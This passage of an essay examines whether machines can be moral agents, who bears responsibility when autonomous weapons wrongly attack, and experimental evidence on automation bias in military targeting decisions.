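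List argues that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his article, objects that requiring "moral" AI asks too much of engineers when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability plausibly fills the gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. An army today can use only the second half of List's condition, the one about legal representatives. In practice this amounts to the allocation claim, since somebody signs for the system whether or not it is a moral agent.

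### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

The dispute over what is inside a machine is largely about *phenomenal consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent doesn't need phenomenal consciousness, because something could have each of the four capacities that moral agency requires without feeling anything. Those capacities are action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

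The argument about action is the simplest. Acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these have no feeling attached. A traveller who takes her passport to Zurich acts on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. The argument about moral concepts is harder. Someone who has a concept can use it in new combinations, so if she can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, she can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Semler accepts that really having a moral concept may require much more than using the word correctly, and does not claim that present AI systems have any moral concepts.

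Critics doubt that machines have the understanding that moral agency requires. Carissa Véliz, one of the sceptics Semler surveys, calls algorithms "moral zombies", which cannot respond to reasons because they are not sentient. A system that has never felt pain could still give "causes pain" a large weight in its decisions. But it is not obvious that the system would understand why pain matters, just as someone deaf from birth would not learn what is wrong with a bad musical performance by reading the reviews.

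This worry is especially strong in war, because so many of a soldier's duties are to limit suffering. Semler may well be right that some moral agent could lack feeling, but such an agent might still be unable to understand the rules about burning people.

### Machines that give reasons

Erskine's criteria have become harder to apply now that language models can discuss ethics. Suppose a staff officer asks a model to help plan strikes on a list of buildings that includes a hospital. The model declines, explains that the laws of war protect hospitals, and offers to remove the hospital from the list. The model appears to have deliberated, reflected and acted.

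The literature survey *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that sceptics distinguish acting *for* reasons from acting merely *in accordance with* them. A driver whose engine fails at a red light has complied with the law, but not because of it. It is also possible to state a reason without having acted on it. A press officer can write an excellent justification for a strike that her superiors ordered for other reasons. Developers train models to decline some kinds of request and to explain themselves, and a model could learn to do both even if its explanations had nothing to do with why it refused.

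One way to test whether a model responds to reasons is to change the facts. If it declined because of the patients, it should reconsider when the officer adds that the hospital closed a year ago and the enemy now keeps rockets there, but not when he types in capitals or says he is a general. A model that reliably passed such tests would, in some sense, be responding to reasons.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the reasons would not be the model's own. A language model typically produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words and drawing one at random. Keshet says this variation is not choice, and that a model does not own its outputs as commitments and reasons do not guide them. He also argues that learned probabilities fully describe how a model works. Taken alone, that point is weak, because a complete description of a person's brain cells might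 not mention her reasons either.

His point about commitment is stronger. An officer who refuses an order has taken a position, and her colleagues can hold her to it later. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, whereas a moral agent would have a stable standpoint. A barrister can also argue either side, but she has views of her own. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, describes what is missing as a unified standpoint from which a subject can evaluate how things are and revise its view in the light of reasons. That is very close to Erskine's reflexive autonomy.

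So language models probably do not change the conclusion about present machines, but they do mean that conversability can no longer serve as a quick test of moral agency. List could treat it as a mark of moral agency in 2021, when few machines could sustain an argument. A chatbot now seems conversable to anyone who talks to it for ten minutes. The evidence that matters is what a system does over months, including when the reason it has given makes its task harder. A model with a lasting memory and steady commitments would be a more serious candidate than one that starts afresh with each conversation.

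### What punishing a machine could achieve

A *moral patient* is a being to which we owe duties for its own sake. A being can be a moral patient without being a moral agent, as a baby is. According to Erskine, a state is an agent but not a patient, because it cannot suffer, although the people in it can. She thinks a synthetic moral agent would not be a patient either. If she is right, Robillard was too quick to suppose that a weapon that was a genuine agent would also have rights or interests. List would consider a stronger moral status for AI systems if they became phenomenally conscious, which he regards as very hypothetical. In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) disagrees with Erskine and List about what makes something a moral patient, arguing that a sophisticated machine without consciousness could still be a fitting object of love, and therefore of moral concern.

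People's instincts are a poor guide to whether a machine can be a moral agent. Erskine retells the story of a mine-clearing robot, shaped like a stick insect, that lost a leg with each mine it set off. When it was dragging itself on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

Patiency matters to punishment because punishment normally hurts the one punished. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* concludes that it is irrational to praise or punish anything that cannot feel emotions such as pride and shame. The conclusion is persuasive for retribution, the idea that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, but people also punish for other purposes.

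Correction works on machines. Menace plays better after losing beads, though nobody thinks its matchboxes deserve punishment. An air force that retrains a recogniser after a bad strike is also correcting a machine, and it needs no theory of moral agency to justify doing so. Deterrence is possible in principle if a system can foresee a penalty and has a goal that the penalty would frustrate, but if engineers can alter the system, that would normally work better than threatening it.

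Punishing a company is different because its directors care what happens to it. A large fine gives the directors of a ferry line a reason to change its procedures. List suggests that an AI system might also have assets or insurance from which to pay compensation. That may be worth arranging because it would benefit victims, but the money would come from whoever funded the system, so a fine would probably change their behaviour, if it changed anyone's.

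Erskine notes that sanctions against a state can harm innocent citizens, which limits what others may do to the state. A machine has no citizens, so that limit doesn't apply, though destroying it might still harm people who depend on it. The lack of citizens also makes the punishment rather empty, because there is nobody inside the machine to reform it or to apologise to the relatives of the dead.

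### Misplaced responsibility

Erskine's practical concern is that people will get the question of agency wrong. She describes two mistakes, both of which she calls *misplaced responsibility*.

People already make the mistake of treating existing tools as moral agents. An officer who sees the software as the real decision-maker may feel that she is only following its instructions, or that she shares responsibility with it. Erskine rejects both ideas because software cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the officer. Even among people, Erskine argues, acting together does not reduce each person's responsibility. She adds that we should expect more of a soldier when a tool improves the soldier's ability to judge and act. That is reasonable when the tool does improve the soldier's judgement, but a tool that gives forty recommendations an hour may make it worse.

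Designers can make the mistake more or less likely. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can find and track a person by itself, but an operator must enter a password and give a manual command before it fires. It also broadcasts the warning "Turn back, or we'll shoot!" Erskine likes the "we" because it reminds the operator that he is part of what is about to happen. We would need experiments to find out how much such reminders achieve.

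The other mistake would be to assume that a synthetic moral agent, if engineers ever created one, would accept the restraints that human soldiers accept. Erskine doubts that it would. A duty to minimise suffering is compelling to us partly because we know what pain is. Soldiers also hold back out of fellow feeling for the enemy, concern for how others see them, or the hope that the enemy will hold back in return. A machine that cannot suffer and has no place in human society might find none of these reasons persuasive. It would not hate the enemy either, which could make it less prone to atrocities than some soldiers. But an agent with reflexive autonomy could choose to break the rules, so nobody could guarantee that such a weapon would behave well.

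Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, allows that there could be artificial moral agents without consciousness, but argues that they would differ from us in moral status and in what they can feel. Those differences matter for relationships and responsibility, and they give us grounds to reserve certain decisions for human moral agents. If that is right, an army could not justify giving a machine a commander's job merely by proving that the machine was a moral agent.

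## Can a machine's act leave nobody to blame?

If present machines cannot take the blame for a killing, any blame must fall on people, and usually someone will be at fault. A contractor may have skipped a test, or an officer may have sent the weapon into a city although its manual ruled out urban use. The case is harder if everybody did their job properly and the weapon still killed people it should have spared. Some philosophers think this would leave a responsibility gap, a wrong for which we cannot fairly blame anyone. Others think no such gap can occur, and still others think such gaps occur all the time and we have learned to live with them.

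### Knowledge and control

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary view that a person is responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives based on them. With machines, we can usually work out who met those conditions from the manufacturer's instructions. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because no user could have expected it. Users learn from instructions, even unwritten ones, how a machine will behave, and so control of it passes from the maker to the user.

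Matthias thinks that machines that learn while people are using them upset this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly blame a person for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behaviour.
2. Some machines keep changing the rules they follow, in response to what they meet in use.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what such a machine will do in a particular case.
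4. So we cannot fairly blame either of them for it.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower. Its software learns by trial and error where people are likely to be waiting, and one day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the software had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also cannot promise to remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias thinks that modern societies cannot do without such machines and so will have to face this gap in responsibility.

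The first premise is the weak one. A woman who drives home drunk cannot predict which pedestrian she will hit, or whether she will hit anyone, but we blame her if she does, because she knew the kind of risk she was taking. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. He calls that a different point, partly because there may have been no safer system to sell. That may be true of lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but an army can usually choose another weapon or decide not to attack.

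### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

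The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk by using it. Sparrow also thinks that the more a system learns from its own experience, the less its choices reflect what the programmers put into it. Blaming them would eventually be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

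Armies tend to prefer holding the commander responsible. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for a weapon that is merely unreliable, but supporters of autonomous weapons advertise them as more discriminating than artillery because they choose their own targets. If a weapon really chooses, the commander's orders influence what it attacks but don't determine it. Sparrow argues that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for the weapon's choice.

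That leaves the machine, which we could punish only if it could suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough that adults do not control his actions but does not understand enough to deserve punishment for them.

This makes using the weapon wrong only if somebody has to answer for deaths in war. Sparrow gives several reasons for thinking that somebody does. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rule that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians applies to people, so it doesn't apply when no person made the choice. And courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. He allows for occasional accidents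 and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

These reasons require different things. A general who explains why she used the weapon and accepts that she must answer for it may give the relatives much of what they are owed, even if she did nothing wrong. But deterrence requires someone a court can punish. Sparrow's argument is stronger if "answering" for a death means deserving blame for that death than if it means answering for the decision that led to it.

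In September 2026, Sparrow applied a similar distinction to a Russian drone that had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, that July. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the drone carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. Interviewed for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow was not convinced that it was fully autonomous. He said someone had decided to attack gas tanks, picked the service station and fired the drone towards it. He compared the drone with the Harpy, an older Israeli loitering munition that attacks air defence radars when somebody switches them on.

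Sparrow said it was hard to get very worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor. He found it easier to see what is wrong with a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. He supports a ban on autonomous weapons, and expects armies to hand over more targeting decisions to machines unless people unite to stop them. But by the standard of his 2007 argument, whoever fired the drone at a service station is responsible for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

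### Sixty wrongful attacks

Suppose an army approves a weapon on the understanding that about 2 per cent of its attacks will hit someone or something that should not be attacked. That would mean about 20 wrongful attacks in 1,000, but the actual number is 60.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the other 40. If each attack had an independent 2 per cent chance of going wrong, the standard deviation would be √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. The total would normally fall between about 11 and 29, and the chance of reaching 60 would be well below one in a billion. So either the true error rate was nearer 6 per cent or the errors had a common cause, such as an enemy trick that fooled the weapon 40 times, and investigators can look for evidence of either.

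None of the philosophers in this debate discusses this example, but their arguments have fairly clear implications for it. For Matthias, the approved rate would not settle the matter. He considers the reply that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, and answers that we cannot use a statistic to rule out errors or to determine who is responsible for them. If the weapon learns in use, he would ask of each of the 60 attacks whether anyone could have predicted and controlled it. If nobody could have, there is a responsibility gap, whether or not the attack was one of the expected 20.

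Sparrow's answer depends on how independent the weapon is. If it resembles artillery, the commander accepted the risk of 20 wrongful attacks and is responsible for them. The makers warned of a 2 per cent error rate, which protects them from blame for those 20 but not obviously for the other 40, because the actual rate was 6 per cent. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, nobody can fairly be held responsible for any of the 60, and the army was wrong to use it, as it would have been even if the weapon had made only 20 mistakes.

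### Errors that an army may tolerate

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, treat the 20 and the 40 very differently. They begin by rejecting Sparrow's responsibility gap, using his own comparison with child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the people those children killed. Similarly, it is negligent to give a learner the car keys and let her drive off alone. If you give a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent to do it, you become responsible for the result.

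Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap, which has always existed in engineering. A bridge has to meet a standard of reliability, which they call its *tolerance level*. Suppose a bridge collapses and kills people after rain so heavy that engineers expect it only once in 300 years, and that strengthening the bridge enough to survive would have wasted money better spent elsewhere. The deaths are tragic, but they are nobody's fault, because nobody had a duty to build a stronger bridge.

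If 2 per cent was the right standard for the weapon, nobody is to blame for the 20 wrongful attacks. The victims had a right not to be attacked, and the army may still owe compensation, but it acted permissibly. Somebody is normally to blame for the other 40, which could be the regulator who approved the weapon without proper tests, the engineers who built it badly, or the commander who used it in conditions it was not approved for.

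We may be unable to say which attacks were the 40. Simpson and Müller compare this to the malaria drug Mefloquine. If regulators allow it to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets the standard. A family whose car the weapon hit might likewise never learn whether their loss was among those the army had tolerated. Investigators could sometimes do better, for example if they found that most of the wrongly attacked vehicles had snow on the roof. Otherwise the families would get an answer only about the weapon as a whole, not about the death that concerns them.

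Much then depends on whether 2 per cent was the right standard. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller defend tolerating some errors on grounds of fairness. They adapt an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 will die. One policy would reduce the expected deaths to 11, but only by making a million of those people five times more likely to die. That is objectionable because it endangers some people for the sake of others. A second policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, so that about ten people die. It doesn't help everyone equally, but it leaves nobody worse off. They think a good enough autonomous weapon is like this second policy, because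 the army's own soldiers escape danger altogether and civilians on the other side are safer than they would be if they faced human troops.

But the comparison has to cover the whole war, not just a single attack. Suppose human troops hit the wrong target in 3 per cent of attacks and the weapon in 2 per cent. An army that no longer risks its own soldiers may well attack more often. If it makes more than one and a half times as many attacks, civilians are in more danger than before, even though the weapon is more accurate.

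Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that nobody yet knows how to set a reasonable standard for such systems, so assuming one comes close to assuming the answer. They also worry that a standard based on technical feasibility lets engineers decide when engineers are to blame. Courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence, for much the same reason. This is a fair warning about how the standard might work in practice, but Simpson and Müller want public authorities rather than engineers to set it, and to license a weapon only after thorough testing.

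### Whether the commander had control

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects an assumption that Matthias and Sparrow share, that commanders cannot control whether an autonomous weapon does wrongful harm. The commander in our example did not choose the 60 wrongful targets, but she decided whether to launch the weapon, and probably where and for how long. If she had kept it on the ground, none of the 60 attacks would have happened, so she could control whether the weapon made mistakes even though she could not control which ones.

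On this view, she is responsible for the expected 20, because she knew roughly how many there would be and went ahead. Whether she also deserves blame depends on whether the attacks achieved enough to justify that harm. Her responsibility for the other 40 depends mainly on when she could have noticed the problem. If the errors came at a steady rate, the weapon had made about 12 wrongful attacks by its two-hundredth attack, instead of the four she expected. A weapon with a true error rate of 2 per cent would do that badly less than once in 1,000 times. She should have grounded it then, before most of the excess errors occurred. This assumes somebody was counting. Armies often learn slowly, or never, whom they have killed, but a commander who did not try to find out has a poor excuse for missing the errors.

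In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly thinks that the military chain of command can resolve Sparrow's problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for knowingly using an unpredictable system that unlawfully kills civilians. It is enough that she understood the system's limits, even if she did not understand how its software reached its result.

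The strongest reply on Sparrow's behalf is that deciding whether a weapon flies gives a commander too little control to be blamed for everything it does. A general also decides whether to send out a disciplined company, but we don't blame her if one soldier unexpectedly murders a prisoner. Excusing her seems right because she couldn't have foreseen the murder, but the same excuse seems wrong for errors when she had a written estimate of how many to expect.

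Daniel Tigard goes further than Himmelreich and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice, which people can extend to new kinds of agent and case. People could respond to the 60 attacks without first settling whom the concept of blame applied to. They would demand explanations, withdraw or correct the weapon, and discipline some of the staff. Tigard could treat both the 20 and the excess 40 in this way, with a harsher response to the 40. Robillard, who also rejects Sparrow's gap, would have to call the 40 either somebody's fault or an accident.

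Tigard is surely right that people would go on holding each other responsible, but that practice can adapt badly. If the army disciplined a junior operator who could not have stopped any of the attacks, it would be holding someone responsible unfairly. Matthias and Sparrow both worry about fairness, and the fact that the practice would continue does not answer that worry.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

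Someone could also close the gap by volunteering. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does.

In a related proposal, Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard describe people who design or use a weapon they cannot fully predict as gambling that nothing will go wrong. These people can be responsible for the outcome if they know they are gambling and accept that they will have to answer for the result. Taddeo and Blanchard think such a gamble is permissible only with non-lethal weapons. They could accept a general's signature as covering the mistakes of the weapon in our example if it disables unmanned radar stations, but they would say the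 general should not have signed if it kills people.

Anyone who does allow the gamble again has reason to treat the 20 wrongful attacks differently from the other 40. A general who signed for an error rate of 2 per cent knowingly accepted about 20 wrongful attacks. It is less clear that she accepted all 60, because people can hardly consent to a risk without knowing roughly how large it is. If she had approved the machine whatever its error rate, she would have accepted all 60, but giving that approval would have been reckless.

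Sparrow's complaint that punishing commanders is unfair is weaker when the commander volunteered, because someone who freely took on a risk has less reason to object to being punished. This doesn't apply to an officer who signed because refusing would have ended her career. Engineers and testers may also have less reason to be careful when one person has agreed to take all the blame.

### When blame is not all that is missing

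Even if a general resigns and the state compensates the victims' families, those families may feel that nobody has been punished for what happened. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks this problem may be harder to solve than the others. When something injures people, they look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to. As robots do more of the harm, this search will fail more often, because robots do not meet the conditions for being culpable and there may be no culpable person either. The result is a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves punishment.

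The gap could be complete for the expected 20 attacks, with nobody to blame. An inquiry into the attacks beyond those 20 might find a careless tester, but he may not be the kind of wrongdoer the families had in mind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also take up Danaher's worry that people will look for a scapegoat, and the careless tester would be a convenient one.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, a 2020 reply, questions the retributive intuitions themselves. It uses a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a moral intuition by looking at where it comes from. If the argument works, the families' wish to see someone suffer may be no guide to what justice requires, but they would still have the wish. After a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at other self-driving vehicles and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. A government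 has to deal with such anger whether or not it is justified.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that most of this debate has been too narrow, because people can fail to be responsible in at least four ways:

- A *culpability gap* occurs when nobody deserves blame, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain to one another what they did and why. A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a computer's diagnosis is an example.
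- A *public accountability gap* exists when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private supplier keeps its software secret.
- An *active responsibility gap* arises before anything goes wrong, when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the training or motivation to carry it out.

One of these can be present while another is missing. A defence minister might be able to tell parliament why the army tolerated 20 wrongful attacks, even though nobody was to blame for them. A supplier who was to blame for the excess might refuse to explain anything. And if the errors mounted for months because nobody thought it was their job to count them, active responsibility failed long before anyone asked about blame. Active responsibility is probably the most useful of the four ideas for an army, since it concerns deaths that people can still prevent.

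### Weapons that keep learning

Matthias believed that machines would have to learn while in use to be practically useful, but this has not generally proved true for weapons. Homeland Security Newswire explains that most AI systems are static, like the recognisers described earlier that stop learning before their release. The Zaporizhzhia drone did not adapt to the battlefield. Nor did the ten "Terminator" drones that, according to a June 2026 report, Ukrainian forces used to find and attack targets without a person in the loop.

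A weapon that does keep learning would undermine the calculation in our example. The army measured the 2 per cent when it tested the weapon, but by the six-hundredth attack it may in effect be a different weapon, and two copies that fought in different valleys may have learned different things. Simpson and Müller want regulators to license robots by type, as they license drugs, but this works for drugs because every pill is the same. The enemy can also interfere with what the weapon learns. If enemy soldiers repeatedly drive ambulances with guns inside towards it, it may learn to treat ambulances as targets.

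Learning therefore makes the gap harder to investigate, because explaining one wrongful attack would require a record of the weapon's settings at that moment and of the experience that produced them. It is less obvious that learning makes the gap harder to close. It is well known that a learning system may change for the worse, and nobody has to leave the learning switched on. A commander who leaves it on without regular retesting has taken a foreseeable risk, and it seems fair to blame her for the extra wrongful attacks that result. There would be a real gap if she retested sensibly and the weapon got worse between tests. But more frequent testing should reduce the number of such attacks, and an army that cannot retest a weapon often enough has a good reason not to let it learn.

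### Whether large organisations already have the gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that culpability gaps are older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies produce them through the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that nobody's share seems large enough to deserve blame. The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was arguably one example. AI adds more people to the chain, and its opacity gives them better excuses. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023) describes Patrick Taylor Smith's proposal to deal with many hands and responsibility gaps together, through a form of collective responsibility.

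In one respect the machine is easier to investigate than the organisation. If the army has kept the program and the recorded images, an engineer can rerun the program many times, changing one detail each time, to find out which details affected its decision. Nobody can do that with a committee, whose members forget things and have reasons to protect themselves.

If human officers had chosen all 1,000 targets and made the same 60 mistakes, we would ask the same questions about whether 20 mistakes were tolerable, who should have noticed the rest and who trained the officers so badly. Some of the mistakes would have been made on good evidence, and nobody would be to blame for those either. But an officer would have looked at each of the 60 cars and decided to attack it, and the family could ask what that officer saw. When the weapon chooses the target, the family can ask why the army used it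 and why it went wrong so often, but there is no one who chose that car and can tell them why.

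## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation still decide?

If an army requires an officer to approve every target that a machine proposes, the family has someone to ask about the attack on the car. But what she can tell them depends on what she did before she approved it. She may have studied the footage and judged that the men inside were fighters, or she may have seen a line on a list and pressed a key. There was a human in the loop either way, but in the second case the machine's output had already settled the matter, as the functional claim holds, and the officer approved the attack without judging the target herself.

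### Why people defer to machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output and neglect evidence against it. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the computer has raised no alarm. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a 1999 experiment in which people watched simple gauges while doing a second task. When an automated aid gave wrong instructions, 39 of the 40 subjects followed them, although they could have checked other information that contradicted the aid. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a computer's advice despite evidence that the computer does better.

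Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its record justifies, so not all deference is bias. An officer who is right about 80 vehicles in 100 would be foolish to overrule a system that is right about 99, unless she had information that the system lacked. But even an officer who defers for good reasons has decided to rely on the system instead of judging the vehicle herself, and the system's output determines how the vehicle is classified.

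People may also supervise more accurate machines less well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, argues that a computer interface can act as a *moral buffer*, which lets its users distance themselves from what they are doing. The effect comes partly from physical and emotional distance. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an authority figure told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent did when the victim was somewhere else. The computer's apparent authority may also matter. People often feel less responsible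 for a task they share with a group, and Cummings thinks users may treat the computer as another member of the group. That would encourage what Erskine calls misplaced responsibility.

Milgram's result is good evidence about distance but little evidence about computers, because an officer who approves targets from a typed list is just as far from the people on it as one who uses a screen. Cummings herself says that researchers do not clearly understand how working through computers affects people's sense of moral responsibility. The evidence for a remedy is better. She reports that people in a flight simulation made fewer errors of both kinds and did the task better when experimenters made them justify their strategies and results.

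### What the experiments found

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether a simulated drone should fire. Participants saw eight images of possible targets, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire.

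When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent of the time in the second (423 people). Accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the robot disagreed to 53.8 per cent afterwards in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their answer 65.1 per cent of the time even when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box.

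The participants seem to have taken the task seriously, since they were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. But they were unsure of their memories, and nobody told them which answers had been right. They also could not easily have worked out that the robot was guessing. If it had been right 90 per cent of the time, it would have disagreed with someone who was right 70 per cent of the time in about a third of the trials (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34), or four out of 12. It actually disagreed in about six, and few people would notice the difference. The experiments are probably better evidence of how little an approver can do when she has no way to check the advice than of gullibility.

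In another experiment, people could often check the advice themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by wing and tail shape, with seven or ten seconds for each. An adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

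How readily participants followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI in general. The estimated chance of switching rose from 20 per cent among people with the least background to 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Knowing a little about AI may therefore be worse than knowing nothing. But the advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people also probably rests on a small group, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

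In 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for other differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that an adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made almost no difference to the civilians.

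This is the most encouraging result for armies, but military training may not explain it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, although the adjusted estimates allow for that.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to algorithms. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in 44 per cent of rounds, we would expect about 520 easier rounds with AI advice. The comparison has 516 trials, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Since the study counts people as following advice only if they switched, a cadet who was already right and kept her answer would count as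 having rejected the advice.

People who have worked with a machine for months may still change a moral judgement after hearing its recommendation. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work on simulated operations for three months with an adviser, which was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a dilemma in which they chose, on a five-point scale, how far to sacrifice soldiers to save civilians or the reverse. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again.

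The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference between the effects of robot and human advice, and no group reconsidered the dilemma without advice. Still, there was no sign that the robot's advice influenced the cadets more than a person's did. It is worrying how easily either kind of advice changed their minds about who should die.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

None of these experiments studied a trained crew using its own equipment under fire. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military threat detection. A real crew has usually practised together, knows some of the errors its system tends to make and may be able to ask another unit what it sees, which should help it catch mistakes. But it may also be exhausted or frightened, and its commander may want more targets by nightfall.

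The advice in the identification tasks was wrong about half the time. An army should adopt a system only if it is much more accurate than that, and if people become less vigilant as machines become more accurate, the experiments could understate the problem. The participants also decided alone, without orders to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army might instruct its staff, through standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with whoever wrote the procedures, and an experiment on individuals would not detect it.

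### The *Vincennes*, the Patriot and Lavender

In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. According to Cummings, investigators found nothing wrong with the ship's software or hardware, but the display did not show the aircraft's rate of climb or descent. To tell whether it was climbing, the crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on paper during a battle.

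Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. Cummings's account supports only the weaker claim that the system held the right data and the crew misread them. In both accounts, people made the decision, and it was worse than the available data would have allowed, so this wasn't automation bias.

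During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootings partly to failures in the automated functions that distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Cummings reports that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that operators with too little training had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They had little to check it against except the same displays. Silence counted as consent, so an operator who was still thinking when the ten seconds ran out had in effect agreed, which is hard to call a decision.

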